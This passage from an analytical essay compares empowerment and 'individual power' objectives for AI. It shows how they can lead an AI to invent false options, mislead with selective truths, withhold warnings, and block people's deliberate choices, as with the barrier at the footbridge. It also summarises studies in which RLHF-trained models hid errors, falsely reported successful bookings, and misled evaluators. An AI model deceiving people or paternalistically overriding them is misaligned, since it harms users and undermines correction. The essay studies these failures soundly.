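So far the AI has been right about the stairs, the exit and the switches. Now suppose it believes a footbridge is rotten, while the person knows that workers repaired it yesterday. In the AI's model, anyone who steps on the bridge falls through. The AI therefore puts up a barrier to protect the person's later options, just as the fence protected the toddler's.

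The person objects that the bridge is safe. How much this changes the AI's estimate depends on how reliable it thinks the person is. Suppose the AI started with a 1 percent chance that the bridge is sound, and expects people to call a sound bridge safe 90 percent of the time. The table shows the probability it should assign after the objection, by Bayes' rule.

| How often the AI thinks people call a rotten bridge safe | Chance that the bridge is sound, after the objection |
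|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 15% |

If designers teach an AI to distrust people's "limited irrational" models, it will be nearer the top row. That may be appropriate with a toddler who doesn't understand that stairs are dangerous. But adults often know more than an AI could about their own neighbourhood or bad knee, and in those cases the AI would be ignoring the better model.

The person could show that they can cross by walking across, but the barrier stops them. An AI that underestimates what people can do is therefore especially hard to correct, because it may prevent the actions that would prove it wrong. If it overestimates what they can do, they are at least free to try and fail.

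Cannell responds to worries about error by arguing that a bad approximation of empowerment would hamper a selfish AI, which seeks power for itself, just as much as one that seeks power for people, so AI developers are less likely to use it. This is a fair point about the method of calculation, but it is less convincing about particular facts. An AI that is wrong about its own options finds out when it tries to use them, but it never has to use the person's options.

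The AI at the footbridge may have exactly the objective that Cannell recommends, and it still needs correcting because it is wrong about the bridge. This counts against his claim that corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction, is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right objective. In the comments he adds that an AI trying to empower someone is also trying to give them power over itself. If that worked, the person could order it to take the barrier down. But the AI would evaluate that order using the same mistaken model, in which obeying leads to a death. A commenter, discussing a different case, says that having to overpower or negotiate with the AI for something one might validly want amounts to "admitting failure".

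### What the person would lose

Even an AI with a perfect model of bridges would have to decide when to stop someone from crossing one. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a person is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, someone may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river.

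Now suppose the person knows that the bridge is unsafe and wants to risk it anyway. An AI that counts options in its own model, and predicts the same fall for both people, treats stopping them as equivalent, because each loses the crossing and keeps whatever options come later. But stopping the person who didn't know protects them from a fall they never wanted, while stopping the one who knew overrides their choice, which people object to as paternalism. The toddler at the stairs is like the person who didn't know, as is someone about to touch a live wire without realizing it. A person who asks for help staying away from a drug has chosen the restriction, so enforcing it takes much less from them than if the AI had imposed it.

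Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that gives a small example of unwanted protection. An assistant in a grid world tries to keep as many states as possible within reach of another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wants. With a long enough planning horizon, the assistant gets out of the way and lets the leader collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocks the leader's path to the reward, because the tunnel itself offers few choices.

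A longer horizon solved the problem there, and Cannell thinks it would also help in Du and colleagues' experiment, where the copilot hovered instead of landing. If the lander had limited fuel and its pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would keep more options open than hovering.

But people also give up options deliberately, and then looking further ahead may not help. One commenter mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree in protest. Cannell replies that the submarine trip trades money for knowledge and a good story, which are forms of empowerment too. He concedes that an AI that cared only about a person's long-term empowerment would never want them to spend money on an expensive meal alone at home, which is why his title says "almost". He would add a model of what people want in the short term. That brings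 back some of the work of learning what people value, though he expects the short-term part to be much easier.

The hardest case in the discussion comes from a commenter, JenniferRM, who imagines deciding to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted only to her empowerment would never want her to give up, and he thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide as well. His example is Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a benign brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even now he would probably choose to have the effects removed. This is a good reason to protect Bob, who would lose only a wish that the tumour gave him, but a much weaker reason to stop JenniferRM's imagined self, who has no tumour and would lose a decision she had centuries to consider. Another commenter points out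 that several countries allow euthanasia.

If there is time, a warning can often separate the two kinds of case. Someone who turns back on hearing that the bridge is rotten has lost nothing, and someone who understands the warning and goes on has chosen the risk. The toddler can't understand a warning, so a fence is reasonable.

An AI that counts options in its own model may sometimes prefer a warning too. In the landing example, the AI prefers a warning to a fence if the warning brings the chance of a fall below 14 percent, because the stairs stay open. But if an adult understands the warning and still means to go over the edge, the predicted chance of a fall stays close to 100 percent, and the AI puts up the fence. People who understand the warning would therefore keep access to the stairs only if they follow it.

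## What goes wrong when options are counted in the person's model?

An AI that counted options in the person's model would mention the library's telescopes. Someone who doesn't know that the library lends them can't count borrowing one as an option, so telling them adds that option. Likewise, learning the right code for the keypad takes a person from 0 bits to 1 in their own model. Neither explanation adds any options in the AI's model.

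Empowerment is calculated as usual, except that p(s′ | s, a) now represents what the person thinks each action would lead to. One advantage is that an AI can't increase a prisoner's options by secretly unlocking their cell, because escape doesn't count as an option while the prisoner thinks the door is locked. Using the person's model also keeps part of the original idea of empowerment, since according to *Empowerment – an Introduction*, an agent has to be aware of its influence as well as have it.

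What people know also affects how well they can plan. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can commit in advance to a fixed response to each order. They prove that, under their objective and with a perfectly rational person, the robot never loses by making the right commitment and usually gains, because the person can plan around a response they know in advance. A robot that maximises classic empowerment has no reason to commit, since it doesn't model what people believe. An earlier paper on the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), explicitly includes people's knowledge of the world and of the AI's actions. Counting options purely within the person's beliefs, which neither paper does, causes serious problems.

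### A code that opens nothing

The AI gets 1 bit for telling the person the right code, but it gets the same for telling them a wrong code that they believe.

| What the person comes to believe | Count in the person's model | Chance that the door opens when they try |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 bits | 0.1% |
| 427 opens the door | 1 bit | 100% |
| 724 opens the door | 1 bit | 0% |
| Each of the 1,000 codes opens a different room | 9.97 bits | 0.1% |

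The real door can provide at most 1 bit, but a false story about 1,000 rooms provides almost 10. Creating a false option also takes only a sentence, while creating a real one may take work. An AI that maximises this count therefore has good reason to prefer false options, which it can create without knowing the code.

The count also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that the code is 427, and the person adopts whatever confidence it expresses. If the AI reports its confidence accurately, the person's count is about 0.76 bits. If it claims to be certain, the count rises to 1 bit, even though the chance that the code opens the door is still 90 percent.

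The more the person trusts the AI, the more it can gain by talking. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's own outputs drive this change. A test at launch could therefore show little effect from any single false claim, even though the same claim would work well a year later.

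A person who tries 724 will find that it doesn't work, and their count will drop until the AI names another code. But people never try most of the options they have. Believing in a fire exit that doesn't exist could raise a person's count for years, so the AI does best by inventing options that people like having and rarely test. Human psychology might make this easier. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) discusses studies in which people preferred actions that gave them a feeling of control to actions with better results, and warns that AI systems could exploit this.

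*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives a general test for such incentives. A system has an incentive to control something if it can affect its own score through that thing. The paper adds that the system won't necessarily act on the incentive. Here the AI can affect its score only through the person's beliefs, whether it gives the honest explanation or the lie, so the feature that rewards it for explaining things also rewards it for making them up. Observation interference in assistance games is different, because there the AI hides things only when this raises the real reward.

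### What the person doesn't know about

An AI could remove an option without lowering the count if the person doesn't know the option is gone. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, someone eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you still expect to have it after dinner. Your model includes the cake until you open the fridge, so the AI loses nothing before then and gains by delaying when you look.

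Some options are missing from the person's model entirely. A person who doesn't know the keypad code still knows that the door could open, but if they have never heard of telescope lending, their model doesn't include borrowing a telescope, and the calculation has no term for it. If the AI has another use for the telescope room, it can clear the room without lowering that person's option count.

The AI has a reason to tell people about the telescopes while they exist, but telling them about telescopes that don't exist would raise the count just as much. Counting options this way also gives the least protection to the people who know least. Suppose an AI manages a patient's appointments and lets the deadline for joining a drug trial pass. By this count, the patient loses an option only if they knew about the trial.

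The person's model also leaves out dangers they don't foresee. The toddler on the landing sees no risk in any direction, so in their model a fence only removes an option, and the AI would take down a fence that was already there.

The AI would also have a reason to keep quiet about danger. If the only outcomes counted are the two banks of a river, a walker who thinks the bridge is sound can stay or cross, which is 1 bit. If the AI tells them that the bridge is rotten and would drop them into the river, they think they can reach only the bank they are on, which is 0 bits. The warning therefore lowers the AI's score by 1 bit.

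Designers could reduce this problem by having the AI forecast what will really happen and use the person's beliefs only to score each later moment. The AI would then warn the walker if the fall would be fatal, since a dead person doesn't believe they have any options. It would still hide bad news that the person was unlikely to discover.

### When actions change beliefs

Klassen and colleagues treat such changes as a separate safety problem. They define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in what agents know or believe, and they count it as a side effect if the objective doesn't explicitly call for it. Knowledge has to be true, so the person with the cake loses knowledge even though their beliefs stay the same.

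An AI can create false beliefs by saying false things, by doing something that others misread, or by secretly changing the world. It can cause ignorance by moving things to places people don't know about. It can also do harm by telling the truth. In one example, Bob thinks the mall is closed, and his assistant correctly tells him that it is open. He goes there during a pandemic and gets infected.

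Their method adapts the extra reward from *Be Considerate*, which depends on the return that others can expect once the robot has finished. It replaces the value function V(s′) with V(h, s), where h is everything the person has observed and s is the real state. What the person will do is determined by h, and s determines what happens when they do it.

The test takes place in a simulated kitchen where the person can't watch the robot or see inside closed cupboards. The robot takes utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, cooks, and leaves. The table shows how much worse off the person ends up with each kind of robot.

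| What happens afterwards | Their method | Robot that ignores the person | Robot that assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person looks for the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B: the person looks for the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C: as A, but the person checks only one cupboard | 0 | Never finds them | 0 |
| D: the robot may knock over a wet-floor sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E: the robot may leave expired food in view | 0 | −8 | −8 |

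The robot that ignores the person puts everything in the corner cupboard, which is quicker. With the researchers' method, the robot takes four extra steps to put each thing back where the person expects it. It also walks around the sign and closes the cupboard with the expired food. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the experiment tests the formula but not whether an AI could work out what people believe.

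A robot that counted options using the person's beliefs would do no better here than one that ignores the person. In A, B and C, the person still thinks everything is in its old place, so moving things doesn't lower the count. In D, the floor looks safe to the person because the sign has fallen. In E, the open cupboard seems to hold something to eat, which counts as an extra option.

Klassen and colleagues point out that their method also has a gap. It discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the person's expected return, so it does not discourage one that never affects what the person does. They suggest penalising false beliefs directly, but note that this would need an explicit model of beliefs and that people accept some false beliefs, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

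### Training for approval

The closest evidence from language models is about approval and perceived success, not counts of options. Most of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this training rewards when people see only part of what the AI did. Let G be the true return of a sequence of states, and let G_obs be the return that the person expects after seeing their part of it. Standard training maximises G_obs. The person's overestimate is

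E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

In their example, an AI fails to install some software and hides the error message. If the person takes the absence of an error as a good sign, training teaches the AI to hide errors. They prove that when the policy that looks best to the person isn't the best, it must increase the person's overestimate of its return, give up some reward to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that the state fully determines what the person sees. The argument is about reward, but the false keypad code has the same structure, with the person's count of options in place of the return they expect.

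Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. RLHF raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits made the evaluators easier to fool.

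Falsely claiming that something worked is closer to giving the person a false option. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a chatbot tried to book things like flights with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error, and training on their feedback taught the chatbot to tell them the booking had gone through. A user who believed this would think they could board a flight when they had no seat on it.

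The closest match is in *RLHS*, where Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on simulated customers. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but an assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two did.

Liang and colleagues scored a purchase as −1 if it lacked what the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. During training, customers' ratings rose while this score fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. When customers instead gave their ratings after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, both the ratings and the score rose. In both cases the assistant was rewarded for customer satisfaction, not for the number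 of televisions the customer thought they could buy.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary use. It used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone who falsely believes that 724 opens the door is more disempowered by this definition, even though their own model now contains more options.

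About 0.076 percent of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048 percent, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got fewer, probably because many of those users expressed regret.

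These rates are rough because the classifiers usually came within one level of human ratings on a scale with only four levels. The study also doesn't show that training on approval caused the problem. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, which predicts what people will prefer, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, and the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

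### Would honesty be enough?

Keeping the person's model but forbidding the AI to lie deals with the simplest case. The AI can no longer say that the code is 724, and an AI that doesn't know the code can't name one with confidence. An AI that knows the code still gets credit for telling the person that it is 427.

But the AI can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose the code was 724 all last year and changed to 427 yesterday. If the AI truthfully says that 724 opened the door every day last year, the person's count rises to nearly 1 bit.

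In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested how far selectively reported facts can mislead an ideal reasoner. Their simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true and says which one they currently favour. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one chooses a fact that supports the user's stated view if either does. In each setting, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim.

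When the user favours the false claim, the sycophantic chatbot has at least one fact supporting it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If that claim were true, an impartial chatbot would report support for it 60 percent of the time. Selecting which facts to report is therefore powerful here, because a user who assumes the chatbot is impartial sees roughly what they would see if they were right.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty less common, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users helped as well, but when the chatbot was also restricted to true facts, the increase in false certainty was still significant once two replies in ten were sycophantic. Warned users were more likely to become falsely certain with the truthful sycophant than with one that could make things up,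 probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. These are simulations of one simple kind of conversation, but real people are unlikely to reason better than the simulated user. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude distorted reality most often by agreeing with what users already believed, and rarely by outright fabrication.

A ban on lying also wouldn't prevent the eaten cake, the silence about the rotten bridge or the toddler's missing fence, because the AI doesn't have to say anything in those cases. It wouldn't help with the expired food either, because there the AI would be showing the person something true.

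Designers could penalise false beliefs instead of false statements. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI's own model predicts, partly because their robot may otherwise gain by misleading people about one another. Extending this penalty to beliefs about doors and bridges would rule out both the lie about 724 and the misleading truth. But the gap is measured from the AI's model, so at the repaired footbridge, where the person is right and the AI is wrong, the AI could reduce the penalty by talking the person out of a true belief.

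A stronger rule would require the AI to tell people about every option and danger it knows of. Where the AI was right and people understood and believed it, their model would match the AI's, and it would hardly matter which one the AI used to count options. But a toddler can't follow the explanation, and an adult doesn't have time to hear everything. The AI would still have to choose what to mention. If it chose whatever raises the number of options in the person's model, it would mention new options before dangers.

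## Can the person's beliefs predict the choice and the AI's model judge the result?

When someone wants to get through the keypad door, their beliefs determine which code they enter, and the lock determines whether the door opens. An AI that counts options in its own model ignores what the person believes, while one that counts them in the person's model ignores how the lock actually works. It could instead use the person's beliefs to predict which code they would enter, and its own model to predict whether that code would open the door. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, revised August 2026) describes such a design.

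### Predicting the choice, then judging it

The design counts goals, where a goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach, such as all the states in which the door is open. For each possible goal, the AI predicts what the person would do if they had that goal and estimates whether they would succeed. It never guesses which goal the person really has.

The prediction uses a value called Vᵐ, which represents how good the person's prospects look to them. For each action a,

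Qᵐ(s, g, a) = E over μ of [ min over aᴿ of E over s′ of ( U(s′, g) + γ Vᵐ(s′, g) ) ]

where E means an average, U(s′, g) is 1 if the next state attains goal g and 0 otherwise, and γ discounts later success. μ is what the person believes other people will do. The AI treats these beliefs as fixed, and they may be wrong. The minimum runs over the AI's own actions aᴿ, so the person expects the AI to do whatever is worst for their goal, except for anything it has committed itself not to do. Few people are that pessimistic about their software. The paper admits that this assumption is "not for realism" and uses it because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments.

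The AI predicts the person's choice from these values. In this model, the person acts out of habit with probability ν and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, with Qᵐ in place of the true returns. Averaging Qᵐ over the predicted choices gives Vᵐ.

The AI then judges the result with a separate value, Vᵉ:

Vᵉ(s, g) = E over people's predicted actions, the AI's real policy and s′ of ( U(s′, g) + γ Vᵉ(s′, g) )

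This formula still uses the person's predicted action, including any mistakes. But it replaces the person's beliefs about other people with the AI's own forecast of them, and it replaces the worst case with what the AI will actually do. Apart from discounting, Vᵉ is the probability that the person would reach the goal.

Suppose someone needs a ladder to get onto their roof and wrongly believes that their neighbour would refuse to lend one. The AI therefore predicts that they won't ask, and Vᵉ for "on the roof" is 0. If the AI tells them that the neighbour would agree, they ask, and Vᵉ rises to 1. An AI that counted options using only its own model would have included the roof even before telling them.

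Both formulas take the next state s′ from the AI's model of the dynamics. The person can therefore be wrong about the neighbour and the AI, but not about how a lock works. In the main version of the design, everyone also sees the full state of the world, so everyone knows the lock's code.

A supplement to the 2025 paper gives a version for partial observation, in which each person remembers what they have seen and assigns probabilities to states based on that memory. This version can describe someone who doesn't know the code. However, its Vᵉ averages over the states that the person thinks possible, not those that the AI does. Someone who is wrongly sure of 724 therefore gets credit for opening a door that will stay shut, the same error that came from counting in the person's model. The supplement presents this version as one of several possible generalisations. Averaging over the AI's beliefs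 about the state instead would remove the error.

### From capability to bits

In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham take a model of human behaviour as given, in the form of a goal-conditioned policy, and no longer build Vᵐ into the definition. The older account of beliefs and habits is now an example in an appendix. Whoever supplies the policy can make it reflect any false belief, including one about a lock.

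The goal-attainment capability C is the discounted probability that a person would reach a goal if they pursued it:

C(s, g) = 1 if s attains g
C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that doesn't attain g
C(s, g) = γ × E over s′ of C(s′, g) otherwise

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For example, the names of the goals shouldn't matter, adding an unreachable goal shouldn't change the total, and the power from two unrelated situations should add up. Someone who could attain each of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment when nothing is random. The conditions don't fully determine C, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the easiest form.

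The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1 so that the measure rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit for any ζ. If they instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, each goal has a capability of one half and the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. That would give 1 bit at ζ = 1, but gives 0 bits at ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. Suppose the only goals are k outcomes that haven't happened yet. A person who fully controls which one occurs has log₂ k bits, a person who faces an even lottery over them whatever they do has −log₂ k bits, and a person who faces a certain outcome they can't change has 0.

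With the goals "open" and "shut", ζ = 2 and no discounting, the three versions give these results at the keypad door:

| Person | 2025, everyone sees the full state | 2025, partial observation | 2026, accurate model of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the code is 427 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Has no idea of the code | 1 bit | About 0 | About 0 |
| Wrongly sure of 724 | 1 bit | 1 bit | About 0 |

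Only the last column matches what happens when these people try to get in. In that column, people who don't know how to open the door get about 0 bits. The door is already shut, so one of the two goals is attained, and the other adds almost nothing.

An AI that uses the 2026 formula gains 1 bit by telling the uninformed person the correct code, 427, and nothing by telling them a wrong one, such as 724. It also gains nothing by making up a story about 1,000 codes that open 1,000 different rooms. Using the person's beliefs to predict the choice and the AI's model to judge the result therefore rewards the AI for explaining things to the person, but not for making things up.

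This method doesn't correct the AI's own errors. Suppose the AI is certain that the code is 555, and the person knows that it is 427. The AI predicts that they will enter 427, expects the door to stay shut, and estimates their empowerment at about 0 bits. It then has a reason to convince them that the code is 555. If they believe it, the AI's estimate rises to 1 bit, but they can no longer get in.

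### Two buttons

The 2025 paper gives an example in which the person's expectations about the AI matter. The person might want task A or task B, and the AI can do either. It can simply do one of them. It can also offer two buttons and commit to a response to each, which in effect labels them. Or it can offer the buttons without labels and decide privately how to respond.

If the buttons have no labels, the AI could respond to either one with the wrong task. In the worst case both buttons fail, so Qᵐ is 0 for both and the person chooses at random. The AI's private plan is consistent, but the person gets the task they want only half the time. The table uses ζ = 2 and a fully rational person.

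| What the AI does | Chance of A if they want A | Chance of B if they want B | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does A without asking | 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Responds to buttons without labels | 50% | 50% | −1 bit | 1 bit |

Channel capacity is the same for both sets of buttons because the person's press determines the task either way. An AI that maximised it would have no reason to add the labels. The person would still choose at random without the unrealistic pessimism, because both buttons would look equally good to someone who averaged over the AI's possible responses instead of expecting the worst.

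The ranking of the lower two rows is harder to accept. A person facing unlabelled buttons has an even chance of getting what they want, whichever task that is, yet the formula gives them a lower score than if the AI picked a task itself. The preference for reliability causes this, and it affects labelled buttons too. If the person presses the right button with probability p, their power is log₂(2p²), which is positive only when p is above about 71 percent. Someone who presses the right button 70 percent of the time would score higher if the AI ignored them and did A.

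In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham now require every state, including the present one, to attain at least one possible goal, so individual power can't be negative. If "neither task done yet" becomes a goal, labelled buttons give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and unlabelled ones log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 while the person is still choosing. Both exceed the 0 bits that remain once the AI has done A. The labels are still worth having, but how a coin toss compares with no choice at all depends on which goals the designers include.

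### Menus, commitments and confirmation

People who sometimes choose wrongly can have too many options. Suppose the AI offers k actions, each of which attains a different goal, to a Boltzmann-rational person with parameter β. They pick the one they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so their power is

log₂ k + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ]

This is largest at about k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 items.

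| Options offered | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Channel capacity keeps growing with the menu, which is plainly wrong for someone who can't find what they want in it. But the supposedly optimal menu isn't very good either, since at β = 3 people get the wrong item nearly half the time. With ζ = 2, the optimal menu lowers the chance of a correct choice to about one half at other values of β too, unless the person is so erratic that the menu has only a few items. A larger ζ would shorten the menu.

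The proof that an AI with this objective should make commitments starts by supposing that the AI binds itself to do exactly what it was going to do anyway. The person could act as before and do equally well for every goal, but they now know how the AI will respond, so they may do better. The proof assumes that there is only one person, who is perfectly rational and doesn't care about the commitment for its own sake.

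In practice, an AI can't describe its whole policy, so the paper considers an AI with a limited number of buttons, each of which it can label with one of its policies. It does best by choosing policies that together serve the person's possible goals well. A variant of k-means can approximate this choice. The AI sorts the goals into groups, finds a good policy for each group, moves each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeats. This gives the person a set of usable commands without the AI learning which goal they have.

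An AI with this objective may also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants A or B and gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time. The AI commits itself to act only after k matching orders in a row, and otherwise starts again. Requiring two orders instead of one raises the chance of doing the right task from 90 to 98.8 percent, and requiring three raises it to 99.9 percent, but each extra order takes time. With γ = 0.99, the 2026 formula gives a capability of 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three, so the AI asks for confirmation once.

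The 2025 formula gives 0.984 for two orders and 0.988 for three, so the AI asks back twice under that formula. The two versions give different results because the older one discounts only failed rounds, so an extra question carries no penalty when no round fails. The newer one counts every step as a delay.

The AI can ask fewer questions when the person makes more mistakes. By the 2026 formula, it asks for confirmation twice if the person gets 30 percent of their orders wrong, but not at all if they get 49 percent wrong, because their confirmations are then nearly worthless. These numbers assume that the AI cares only about the person's present power. If it also cares about their later power, it asks more often, because the person can still choose while it waits. An AI that maximised channel capacity wouldn't ask, since mistakes don't affect its count.

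### Options that a person can't use or might misuse

In another example from the 2025 paper, an AI opens boxes of switches. Each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on a minority of the switches in each box, but only the AI can read the rest, and it can't talk. It hands over the readable switches and keeps the others, because handing those over would take time and wouldn't let the person attain any more goals. The person gains power with every box, but less than the AI does.

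This follows from counting only what people can use. Channel capacity would give the AI a reason to hand over every switch, even though the person would have little idea what most of them did. The combined count doesn't treat those poorly understood switches as usable options, but it also lets the AI accumulate whatever people don't understand. If the AI could talk, it might explain some of the switches, as it would the keypad.

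Predicting behaviour also leads the AI to withhold things. The paper describes a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. Suppose someone who is awake can attain the equivalent of 100 goals, and the AI discounts the future by 1 percent per step. The AI then provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

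That is sensible protection against an accident or a passing mood. But the calculation uses only the probability that the person takes the pill, not their reasons. The AI will therefore keep the pill from someone who has thought about it for years and clearly wants it, because that person is very likely to take it. Counting options in the AI's model led to the same result with the unsafe bridge, and adding the person's beliefs doesn't change it.

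### Five runs in a grid

The only experiment in the 2025 paper is a proof of concept. In a small grid world, a locked door separates a person from a green square they want to reach. They can't open the door, but a robot can fetch the key. The robot doesn't know about the green square and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

Heitzig and Potham ran the training in two phases. They first built a table of values for the simulated person by trial and error, one goal at a time. The robot then learned its own policy, with a reward based on individual power, at ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

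The result shows that an AI can learn to help a person from this objective without guessing what the person wants. It doesn't test combining the person's beliefs with the AI's model, because the simulated person could see the whole grid, had no false beliefs about it, and had no one else to hold false beliefs about. An AI that counted reachable cells in its own model would also have had good reason to unlock the door. The 2026 paper contains no new experiments and leaves them to a companion paper.

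### False beliefs that help

Lying about the keypad brings the AI nothing, because the false code doesn't open the door. But the AI can gain by giving people a false belief that makes them more successful. Suppose someone knows the timetable but always leaves home late, and misses the train three times in ten. If the AI tells them that the train leaves ten minutes earlier than it does, they catch it every time. Their capability for "on the train" rises from 0.7 to 1, and the AI gets credit for the lie.

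A perfectly rational person who acts alone could never gain from such a lie, since the truth would lead them to the best action for each goal. Such a lie can help when people make mistakes or when the outcome depends on several people. In an example from the 2025 paper, two fully rational people each have a single goal and can cooperate or defect. The table gives each person's chance of attaining their goal.

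| What they believe about each other | What they do | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the other to cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Both are right | The first cooperates, the second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both expect the other to defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each person's better reply is the opposite of the other's action (cooperate if the other defects, defect if the other cooperates). So if both people have correct beliefs, one of them always does badly. The AI's objective gives extra weight to whoever has less power, and it ranks the bottom row highest. If the AI can influence what they expect, it makes each of them believe the other will defect. Each then expects a 1/3 chance (Vᵐ) but actually has a 3/4 chance (Vᵉ).

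Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is a fault, since it happens only when it increases people's total power. The two people are better off on average. But someone may also want to know the truth about the other person, and the formula counts that only if the designers include states of knowledge among the possible goals.

Their proposed penalty on the gap between people's beliefs about others and the AI's forecast would apply directly here, because each person is certain of defection but meets cooperation. How well it works depends on details that neither paper settles. If the gap is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, it is infinite, so any positive weight on it would stop the AI. A bounded measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives 1 bit per person, and the AI might accept that penalty. Neither measure would detect the lie about the train, because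 it concerns a timetable and not what other people will do.

### A convenient model of the person

The combined count depends heavily on the model of the person's behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that this model could drift into "wishful thinking". Training could produce an inaccurate but convenient world model that makes people look more powerful than they are.

In the menu example, a person with 19 options and β = 3 has 2.40 bits. If the AI raises β to 5 in its model, the model predicts that the person will choose correctly 89 percent of the time, and the count rises to 3.92 bits, although nothing has improved for the person. To gain those 1.5 bits honestly, the AI would have to organise the menu better or help people think.

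The same thing can happen with knowledge. If the model wrongly predicts that someone will enter 427, the AI credits them with 1 bit and has no reason to tell them the code. The count then fails exactly as counting in the AI's model did. Wrongly predicting that someone won't enter 427 does less damage here, because the AI only tells them something they already know. With the coma pill or a fence, though, underestimating people means restricting them for no good reason.

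As a partial safeguard, the AI in both papers maximises only softly. It takes higher-scoring actions more often, but not always, so it doesn't fully exploit a flaw in the measure. It therefore sometimes takes actions it expects to be worse. Soft maximisation doesn't correct the AI's model of the person, which has to be based on evidence about what they know and do.

### What an observer could learn about the goal

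Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (Heitzig among them) connect individual power to empowerment in a paper from November 2026. The link is a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much someone who watched what happened could learn about what the person wanted. They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's real actions ≤ empowerment

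The right-hand step holds because empowerment takes the maximum over every way of acting, and the person's real behaviour is one of those ways. The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does.

The left-hand step uses a guessing argument. An observer sees which goal the outcome attained and guesses that the person wanted it. If there are N equally likely goals and no outcome attains two of them, the guess is right with probability at least 2^I / N. Let e be the largest possible error rate, 1 − 2^I / N. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives the floor

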